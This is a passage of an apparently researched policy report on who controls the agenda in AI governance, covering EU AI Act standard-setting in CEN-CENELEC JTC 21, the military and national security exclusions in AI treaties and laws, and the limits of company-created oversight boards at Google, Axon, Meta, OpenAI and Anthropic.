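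The boards announced a rule with a date, and it applied to subjects regardless of merit. They acknowledged that some of the postponed proposals met a market need. Like a committee chair who schedules no hearing, they could keep a proposal off the agenda without rejecting it.

But the pause may have hurt companies as much as campaigners, since a proposal that meets a market need probably has a company behind it. Some social subjects also stayed on the list. ETUC's December 2025 edition still mentions work on the environmental impact of AI, tools for handling ethical issues, and assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights, none of which is obviously part of the request. These projects may have started early enough to avoid the pause.

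The pause therefore did the most to keep the agenda as it stood in September 2025. Anyone who noticed a new kind of harm that autumn had to wait, and the length of the wait depended on the working group. The engineering group, which drafts the standards on bias and on datasets, still had no working draft of either in December, so new proposals to it faced one of the longest waits.

Delay can also push aside a subject within a requested standard. The group working on risk management had received contributions toward a catalogue of risks, but set them aside to finish the main text sooner and planned to return to the catalogue in 2026. A company could therefore read a standard on how to manage risks before anyone had agreed on a list of the risks to look for. A company with little experience of discrimination law might then miss some of them in good faith.

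It is hard to know whether the pause changed any standard, because JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from seeing which proposals had to wait and who had made them. A pause is also a reasonable way to use a small number of experts, provided the boards lift it once the requested drafts have been through enquiry and don't extend it for another deadline.

### Six drafts and a vote that members may skip

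Two weeks later, the boards asked for a small drafting group to finish the six delayed drafts. They also decided that if a draft passes the vote at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without the formal vote that normally follows.

The boards cited delays to the standards as their reason. The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, and the boards were now aiming for the last quarter of 2026. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organizations with a guaranteed place. The small group's drafts would still go to the full working groups for information and final comments, and then to public enquiry.

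Leaders of several of the AI standards projects objected within days. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they asked the boards to restore consensus-building and argued that giving drafts to handpicked experts broke the organizations' internal rules and the basic principles of standards work. They had an interest in the old procedure because they stood to lose control of their own projects, but they also knew best what the new one would change. The chair of JTC 21 drew up a plan to carry out the decisions while taking experts' concerns into account.

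The second measure could matter more than the first. Normally, national members vote on a draft at enquiry and send comments, the experts revise the text, and the members vote again. A member who dislikes one clause can vote yes the first time, ask for a change, and vote no later if nothing happens. When the boards skip the second vote, the member can no longer threaten to do this. It must either reject the whole draft at enquiry, delaying a standard everyone is waiting for, or accept the draft with the clause. CEN and CENELEC said that comments on such a draft would be addressed in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would start work on as soon as the current one was published.

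Suppose a draft standard on human oversight lets a company meet the requirement with a supervisor who reviews one automated decision in a thousand, and the Danish member wants one in fifty. Under the normal procedure, the member could trade its final vote for a rate in between, but under the new one it gets a promise to discuss the matter later. By then, companies will have built their systems around the first version and will have good reason to oppose a stricter one.

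National members can still block a draft if enough of them vote against it at enquiry. The calendar JTC 21 presented in November 2025 also included time to resolve comments, within strict limits, so experts may be able to fix the worst problems before publication.

Whether a small group was the right remedy depends on what caused the delay. At the November plenary, Commission officials blamed a shortage of technical expertise and supported the boards. If they were right, it made sense to concentrate the work among the few people already doing it. But Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the year lost over ISO/IEC 42001 suggests some of the delay came from disagreement about substance. A small group can also end a disagreement quickly, but the result depends on who is in it. Experts who were already active would probably include some from ANEC and ETUC, though large companies can afford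 to keep more people active than anyone else.

### How much bias is acceptable

Harmonized standards used to deal with matters such as whether a toy catches fire. Researchers cited by Corporate Europe Observatory have pointed out that the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. An engineer can test a toy against a limit that almost everyone accepts, but no such limit exists for discrimination. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus more on the process a company follows than on the result, which he said can make it harder to enforce a particular outcome.

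A hypothetical hiring system shows the difference between a standard about process and one about outcomes. A thousand men and a thousand women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the system shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. A process standard might require the company to measure the gap, look for its causes, try to reduce it, decide whether any remaining gap is acceptable and keep a record. The company could do all this and still shortlist 60 fewer women than men. An outcome standard might require the smaller number to be at least 90 percent of the larger one. The system would fail that standard, because it shortlisted 240 women and would need at least 270.

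Under the first standard, a woman who missed the shortlist could prove that the gap existed and still not show that the company had broken the standard. She might still win a case under equality law, which applies either way. But the company would be presumed to comply with the AI Act, and a regulator who disagreed would have to explain why a system that had passed every step was still unlawful. Shrishak likewise said that a company can tick all the boxes "and then the harm may still be there".

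ETUC's December newsletter describes the draft standard on bias as covering bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" of the system, in the context of the AI Act. On a literal reading, the companies that make and use a system would have a large say in what counts as bias in it. A bank that specified its lending software to favor applicants from certain postcodes might not regard the result as unwanted, although rejected applicants would. The reference to the Act may rule out the worst readings, and the text was still a draft.

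There are good arguments for leaving numerical limits out. The right limit for a hiring tool may be wrong for cancer screening, where missing a tumor in one group does much more harm than interviewing an applicant who would otherwise have been rejected. With a fixed limit, companies would also know how much they could discriminate without consequences. And engineers on a standards committee have no democratic mandate to decide how many women a hiring tool may wrongly turn away.

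The last argument also counts against leaving the question to the companies. Article 9 of the Act requires that the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions be "acceptable", but legislators did not define the word. If the standards describe only the steps for reaching that judgment, the company selling the system decides what is acceptable. Neither Parliament nor the committee has considered the question, and each can say the other is responsible for it. Courts may eventually answer it, but only case by case and after harm has occurred.

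Shrishak thinks industry's most important victory was persuading legislators to treat a social issue as a technical one. If so, the exclusion happened through framing, before JTC 21 started work. BEUC, the European consumer organization, also looks for a remedy at the legislative stage. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposes that laws relying on harmonized standards should be detailed enough to leave standards bodies little room for interpretation. It also wants the Commission's internal review board to check that proposals for such laws don't delegate lawmaking to those bodies. Elected politicians would then debate how much bias is acceptable, though they may be as reluctant to set a figure as the engineers were.

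### How far the Commission intervenes

The Commission has intervened in the AI standards more than it usually does. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the requirements' level of detail, the standards' scope and structure, and how the standards fitted together. Later that year, the Commission sent back the cybersecurity draft with a list of improvements, and the drafting team rewrote it.

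The Commission's criteria also limit how far a standard can rely on process requirements. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. They should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. A bias standard that only required companies to reflect and keep records would have trouble meeting these criteria.

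There is substantial evidence against the view that industry writes its own rules and the Commission approves them. The best example is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that companies wanted but the Commission rejected because of how it treated people's rights. Corporate Europe Observatory's study reports the dispute but emphasizes the companies' numbers and tactics more than their loss.

The Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law's requirements. This doesn't settle whether the acceptable amount of bias is technical content or a legal requirement. If it is technical content, the Commission can't insist on a limit, and if it is a legal requirement, the Commission can insist only that the amount be "acceptable".

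The Commission can write its own rules, known as common specifications, if the standards are inadequate. In early 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it was willing to reconsider after seeing the results and thought it might issue guidance to fill gaps. It probably has more influence while the drafts are still open, because rejecting a finished standard that arrived years late would leave companies with nothing to follow and would be hard to defend to them.

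### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of the meetings, and to improve the balance of interests. It based its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court held that the Commission must monitor the work on harmonized standards in detail, and in 2024 it held that these standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

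The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September with a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards organizations produced or how they produced it, a position that seemed hard to reconcile with the court's rulings.

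The Commission replied in February 2026 that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal. Drafts and minutes have no legal effect before then, so in its view the 2024 judgment did not apply to them. It argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude any company that makes AI systems.

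That objection is sound, since a committee writing standards for AI systems needs people who build them, but it doesn't apply to disclosure. A rule can require experts to disclose who pays them without barring them, and disclosure was most of what Corporate Europe Observatory had asked for. The Commission answered that point less fully, saying that somebody would have to assess the effect on the organizations' business model. The Commission itself could not look up who employed the experts, because even the platform that members use shows only which national body appointed each one.

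In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, Anjinho wrote that important issues remained, and asked her staff to find out whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness. She closed the case on November 25, 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organizations accountable, it reviewed the substance of their work, and it was trying to increase civil society participation. She nevertheless encouraged it to press the organizations for more transparent procedures and made several suggestions.

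The decision clears the Commission, but the Ombudsman can investigate only EU institutions, so it did not rule on whether companies have too much influence on JTC 21. The secrecy also makes the charge of agenda control hard to test. Minutes could show whether someone had proposed a limit on bias, who had opposed it and what reasons they gave. Without them, outsiders cannot tell a proposal that the experts discussed and rejected from one that nobody dared to make. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct asks participants not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation when they use meeting information that is not in the official minutes.

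### What had legal force by late 2026

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over the life of an AI system. ANEC's experts had worked on it from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It has had legal effect since October 14, following its citation in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

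EN 18286 is mostly about process because the AI Act itself requires companies to have a quality management system. Quality management was also probably one of the easier subjects to agree on once the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 had ended. The working group approved its draft unanimously on October 14, 2025, exactly a year before the standard took effect.

The bias standard was much further behind. In December 2025 the experts expected a first working draft around the turn of the year, and they still had to agree on it among themselves. If the remaining stages take as long as they did for EN 18286, the standard can't have legal effect before 2027. That may still be early enough, because the Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other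 support were available, and legislators amended the Act in July 2026. Anyone who wants the standard to include a limit on bias therefore has some time left to ask for one, but only through a national standards body or at the public enquiry.

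## Exclusion written into the rules: military and national security AI

The standards that JTC 21 is writing will not affect an intelligence service that uses AI to look for terrorists, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes that use. The European Parliament voted for the text containing this exclusion. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and the UN resolution that set up an expert panel on AI have similar provisions. Bachrach and Baratz were interested in issues that disappear before anyone decides on them, so these scope clauses are a hard case for them, because governments decided on the exclusions and published them.

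### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as the ministry that hires it. Recital 24, an introductory paragraph that explains the clause, addresses systems with several uses.

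| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells targeting software only to armies | No |
| An army adopts a commercial image recognition system to find targets | Not to the army's use, though the company's civilian sales remain covered |
| A company sells one face recognition system to both the police and an intelligence service | Yes for the company and the police, but not for the intelligence service's own use |
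| An army lends its surveillance software to the police for a festival | Yes, and the police must make sure that it complies |
| An intelligence service uses results from a system run abroad, only for national security | No |

The purpose matters more than the technology, so the same software can be inside the law for one customer and outside it for another.

### How governments widened the exclusion

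The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. That autumn, EU governments submitted written comments, collected in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). At least nine of them (the Netherlands, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Spain, Sweden, the Czech Republic and France) wanted to exclude national security too. Most relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state.

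The Czech government had a practical objection too. It read the proposal as exempting a security agency that built its own AI, but not one that bought the same system from a company. It also worried about the word "exclusively", since a country might one day use its missile defenses against an asteroid.

Sweden and France were thinking about the EU's Court of Justice, which had ruled in 2020 that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Sweden concluded that the treaty article might not be enough and that the Act needed an explicit clause. France noted that the Commission already considered national security to be outside the Act, but that several institutions feared the court would disagree unless the text excluded it.

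Malta, by contrast, wanted the Act to cover military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and an assessment of the effects on human rights.

Slovenia, then chairing the Council's negotiations, added national security to the exclusion about five weeks after the deadline for comments. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), justified this by Article 4(2). It excluded military AI on the grounds that public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework".

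The main opponents were digital rights groups. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper endorsed by Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and others, accepted a more narrowly worded exclusion for military operations but objected to a blanket exemption for national security. ECNL saw no reason why a spy agency should want software that failed the Act's basic requirements, such as accuracy and security. It also doubted that anyone could separate national security from ordinary policing in advance, because developers build the same tool for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat.

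*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) cites internal minutes of ambassadors' meetings, in which the French representative said in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments later backed France. According to Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, the Parliament and the Commission proposed a compromise during the final negotiations. The governments did not give way, and an anonymous source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles "and we lost it".

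### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's convention treats defense separately from national security, and Article 3(4) excludes defense altogether (Council of Europe, 2024). The organization's founding statute of 1949 already keeps it out of national defense, so nobody had to win an argument for the exclusion during the AI negotiations. The European Commission (2025) gives the statute as the basis for the clause.

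The national security clause is less absolute. Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. Those activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption, which is a little too strong, although the condition mostly repeats duties countries already had.

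Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar, attributes the clause to the same desire for discretion that shaped the AI Act. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), she finds the clause particularly hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights, also a Council of Europe treaty, has no such exclusion. Governments bound by that Convention can still lose a human rights case over an AI system that the newer treaty doesn't cover.

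Critics of the clause had some access to the talks. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Eleven states from outside the organization also joined, including the United States, Israel, Japan and Canada. During the negotiations, ECNL warned in EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) that excluding the same systems from both the convention and the AI Act would leave a "huge regulatory gap".

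### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts write a yearly report, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss it. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain. The Assembly had used the same limit in March 2024, in an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, so diplomats already had wording they could reuse. It is harder to tell who insisted on the limit in 2025 than who did in the European cases.

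This clause is narrower than the European ones because it mentions only the military. On a plain reading, the panel could write about face recognition used by an interior ministry, or even by a civilian intelligence service, but not about software that picks targets for an air force.

Because the limit is written down, members of the UN panel don't have to guess what is excluded, and a government that dislikes the limit knows which sentence to change.

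### An ordinary decision, or agenda control?

For the people who wrote the AI Act, the exclusion of military and national security AI was an ordinary decision. Malta and the rights groups had raised the issue, and negotiators argued about it for two years before one side lost. It therefore doesn't count as a nondecision, a term that leaves out proposals a body considered and rejected.

Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* (2024). The vote is weaker evidence of consent to Article 2(3) than the margin suggests, because members were voting on a package that had taken months to negotiate, and anyone who disliked only that clause had to weigh it against more than a hundred other articles. The negotiations that settled the clause also took place largely in private, and the Council released only part of the governments' 2021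 comments, after Slovenia had already changed the draft.

Once the Act became law, the clause limited the agendas of other bodies. Suppose a national regulator receives a complaint that an intelligence service's software confuses people with similar faces. The regulator can't investigate it under the Act, however good the evidence is. Legislators decided on the exclusion openly, but it acts as gatekeeping against a regulator that never had a vote on it.

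The Swedish and French comments show that some governments intended the exclusion. They wanted explicit wording because they expected the Court of Justice to take up national security cases if the text lacked it. Debnam wanted proof of intent, which documents rarely provide as clearly as these comments do.

The convention's defense clause is closer to Schattschneider's mobilization of bias, because the rule behind it dates from 1949 and was not written with AI in mind. The governments negotiating the convention could still have looked for another organization that had no such rule.

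It seems reasonable to call an exclusion agenda control only where somebody wanted the body to deal with the excluded subject and the people who drafted the clause knew it. Without that limit, the term could cover a toy law that keeps the toy regulator from inspecting cars, which nobody would call agenda control. The AI Act's national security clause clearly meets this standard, but the evidence is thinner for the UN resolution.

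### Where the military questions went

Slovenia's argument about international law implied that military AI would be considered elsewhere. Estonia had likewise asked for the Act to explain that autonomous weapons came under the relevant international law. The existing laws of war apply to such weapons, but new rules made specifically for them have been much harder to get.

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Before the November 2026 conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States,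 Russia and Israel opposed them.

On November 21, after 13 years of discussion, the conference agreed to start developing rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries committed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, since the secretary-general had wanted a binding deal that year. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

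The supporters of binding rules got a deadline and a task, which is more than a consensus rule often allows. The Science Diplomat reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, so the two-year timetable was a concession. But the same countries can refuse again in 2028.

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can veto a resolution. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons, with 166 countries in favor and three against, and its first resolution on military AI more broadly. These resolutions keep the subject on the agenda but are not binding.

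The Netherlands and South Korea also started a separate series of conferences on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). The first was in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a voluntary blueprint, though China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Participants can discuss uses that are largely left out of the Geneva talks, such as software that helps officers plan an attack. So far the conferences have produced only voluntary texts, and fewer countries endorsed the 2026 text than the 2024 one.

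None of these venues was designed for national security AI outside the armed forces, such as an intelligence service's face recognition. The European clauses therefore moved military questions to a slow venue but left much of the surveillance by civilian agencies to national law and the human rights courts.

### Did leaving defense out make agreement possible?

Defenders of these exclusions say that civilian rules would not exist without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exemptions in the Council of Europe's treaty as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

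The treaty is the best case for this argument. The United States and Israel helped to negotiate it and signed it in September 2024. Both then opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It is hard to imagine either of them signing a convention that covered weapons. The comparison isn't perfect, because American policy changed with the new administration in 2025 and because a country that signs a treaty isn't bound by it until ratification. Article 3(1) contains another concession, which lets each country choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

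The EU's voting arithmetic gives the argument some support. At least four countries that together have more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law like the AI Act. France and the eight governments that backed it represent a little over 40 percent, so they could have stopped the Act. The French ambassador's words suggest that France at least might have tried.

The governments with enough votes to block the Act may not have been willing to do so, though, because several of them wanted it for other reasons and a compromise on national security had been proposed. Even the rights groups accepted that military operations should stay out. The need for agreement explains the military exclusion fairly well, but it doesn't show that the national security exclusion had to be as wide as it is.

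The UN resolution is a weaker case. Excluding military AI may have helped the resolution pass the General Assembly, but it was not enough to win over the United States, which voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

### Does dual-use AI slip through?

Sweden said in 2021 that very few AI systems are developed exclusively for national security or defense, and that most are dual use. Critics fear that dual-use systems will escape regulation because a government can always cite their military or security uses.

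The AI Act mostly prevents companies from using the military and national security exclusion to avoid its requirements. Under recital 24, a developer that sells one system to both hospitals and armies has to meet those requirements. It could avoid them only by building a separate version for security customers. Vogiatzoglou doubts that this would pay, and thinks the exception may serve "more as a power play" than as something governments use in practice. Data protection law also still applies when an agency gets personal data from private companies, according to Verfassungsblog.

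The gap is in how customers use the system. A face recognition program may have passed every test the Act requires, but an intelligence service can use it in ways the Act prohibits for the police. The tests may also be of little help in judging military uses. If a developer tests an image recognition model for use in warehouses, the results are almost no evidence of whether it can tell a farmer from a soldier.

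ECNL cites Pegasus as an example of how governments stretch the national security label. NSO Group sold the spyware for national security, but governments allegedly also used it for ordinary law enforcement, and abused it there too. Pegasus predates the AI Act and isn't mainly an AI system, so it is better evidence that governments are tempted to stretch the label than of how the Act's national security exclusion works in practice.

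Hungary is closer to a real test. In 2025 it made taking part in Pride events an offense and used face recognition against protesters. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* says this may directly breach the Act's ban on certain uses of face recognition in public, and that rights groups had urged the Commission to hold Hungary accountable. At that point Hungary had not invoked the national security exemption.

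In the best-known case, Hungary's, the government didn't need the exemption. To claim it, Hungary would have had to argue that a Pride march threatened national security. The Court of Justice reserves that term for activities capable of seriously destabilizing a country's fundamental structures, so the argument looks hopeless. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could use the exemption against climate protests, but police would have to meet the same definition.

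The exemption could still give a government time before a court ruled against it. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI in Brussels, told Maggiore and colleagues that oversight usually starts only after a violation. A marcher the police had identified and fined could wait years for a ruling that the cameras were illegal, and might decide in the meantime not to march again.

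## Company control over what boards and advisers consider

AI companies often write the rules for the boards and councils that are supposed to oversee them, whereas the intelligence services that are exempt from the AI Act did not write that exemption themselves.

A company that creates a board or advisory body can use the body's rules to limit what members discuss. The company drafts the charter, which defines what members may consider, and usually appoints at least the first members. It may also reserve the right to put items on the agenda. Even members who are free to raise anything depend on the company for information, since they can't ask about a product they have never heard of. If the body only gives advice, the company can keep that advice private, which removes most of the embarrassment of ignoring it. A company that can dissolve the body also has influence over members who want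 it to survive.

| Body | Who chooses members | What members can take up | Published advice | Who can end or override it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external AI council | Google | Broad AI ethics questions, in theory | A summary report was planned | Google | Dissolved in April 2019 |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Mainly products Axon brought to it | Yes | Axon | Nine members resigned in June 2022; Axon created a new council |
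| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta chose the first co-chairs; the board and its trustees now share the task | Appeals and referrals within limits Meta agreed to | Yes | Meta can decline policy advice and controls future funding | Active in early 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Any safety or security decision | Rarely | The foundation's board, within an agreement with California | Active in November 2026 |
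| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | Questions about healthy use of AI | Not routinely | OpenAI | Active in January 2026 |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Board elections, briefings and risk reports | No | A large enough majority of shareholders | Four trustees and one vacancy in October 2026 |

### Councils that can only advise

Google announced its council on March 26, 2019. The eight members were to meet four times that year and consider subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before its first meeting.

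The council's members never had a chance to raise a question, but not because Google was suppressing one. The pressure came from Google's own staff and was about who should sit on the council. The council was vulnerable because it did not exist independently of Google, which could end it in nine days without asking the members.

Axon's board lasted much longer. In 2019 Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. It later consulted the board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. After about a year of discussion, the members voted eight to four against the trial. A few weeks later, in June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

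The board had spent its year on police drones and had not studied drones in schools. Members said Axon told them of the plan shortly before announcing it, and that they pleaded with the company to hold back. They then published their objections, nine of them resigned, and Axon paused the project. They had to go public to raise a question that Axon had not properly put to them. But members can resign only once, and Axon chose the next council's members. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face recognition, a use the old board had advised against.

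According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), members of the company's well-being council were to advise it, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. On October 14, the day OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that council members unanimously opposed this "adult mode" when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026. They expected it to lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and thought minors would get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them that it intended to go ahead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the company continued work on the feature, although its age-detection system had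 at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults.

The council's members discussed this subject and said what they thought, so this was not a nondecision. But Altman had publicly promised the product three months before the briefing, so OpenAI would have had to break a promise to follow the council's advice. Had it consulted the council in September, it could have followed that advice by making no announcement. A company that consults its advisers late can let them discuss everything and still leave them little to influence except the details.

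### Meta's limits on admissible cases

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, is much harder to ignore. Meta funds it through a separate trust. The board chooses its own cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but need not adopt.

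The rules on which cases Meta's Oversight Board may hear limit what it can consider. When the board began work in October 2020, users could appeal only if Facebook had removed their post. From April 2021, they could also appeal Facebook's decisions to leave other people's posts online. The rules also excluded private messages on WhatsApp and posts that Meta had removed to comply with local law. Users cannot appeal the ranking system itself, which determines how many people see a post.

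Board members tried to get around this limit in 2021, when they reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. They sent the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. Among other things, it would not say how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. Without this information, the board recommended that Facebook investigate its own contribution to the tensions that led to the attack on the US Capitol.

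They have had more success when a case naturally raised a wider question. In 2024 the board reviewed a misleading video of President Biden, edited without AI. Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said, so the board agreed that the video could stay up. But it called the policy incoherent, and two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of altered content.

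Meta can still make its largest decisions without a case going before the Oversight Board. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board complained in April that Meta had announced these changes hastily, but by then it could only recommend that Meta study their effects.

### Bodies with legal powers

Directors normally have the legal right to discuss anything a company does, but that right is of little use if nobody tells them what the company is doing. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left, including Toner. *Who Has the Power to Stop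 an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over AI safety.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has stronger written powers than the other five bodies in the table. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets the committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, so the committee can act on a danger that OpenAI never listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes another provision that lets the committee review decisions and require reports from the company's leaders, though the board holds the power to reverse a decision.

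The committee still has to step in to stop a release, because releases don't normally need its consent. An internal group assesses the risks and makes recommendations, then Altman or someone he designates decides. If the committee hears nothing alarming, the release goes ahead. Stelling and colleagues also quote a clause that allows OpenAI's leaders to decide without the internal group.

Stokel-Walker explains that two people who follow the committee's work closely have some distance from the commercial company. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but has no vote. But many of the foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

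Outsiders can't tell whether the committee has ever raised a question that OpenAI would have preferred to avoid. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works mainly through appointments. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters. The seven founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on those matters, which include the election of the remaining directors.

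The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted three directors chosen by the trust in early October, three chosen by other shareholders and one vacant seat that belonged to the trust. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. Until the trustees filled the seat, their directors could not outvote the rest of the board.

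The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust once had to rely mostly on what the company sent them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes their right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business. Anthropic also consulted the trustees on changes to its safety policy and gave them its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The company also has to brief the trust regularly.

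The new power lets trustees who doubt the company's reasoning request a review, though this is weaker than a right to insist on one. Their formal role previously depended more on what Anthropic wrote. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which describes the policy as it stood in February, the trust and the board had to approve a risk report if the company's decision to proceed rested partly on "marginal" risk, meaning the danger its model added to what competitors were already doing. Anthropic wrote the report, so it had the first say over whether this condition applied.

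The public record doesn't show whether trustees have used this power. Their agreement with the company is not public, and loops notes that the trust has no duty to publish anything about it. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under undisclosed provisions. It is less clear whether those decisions include releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such a decision to the board.

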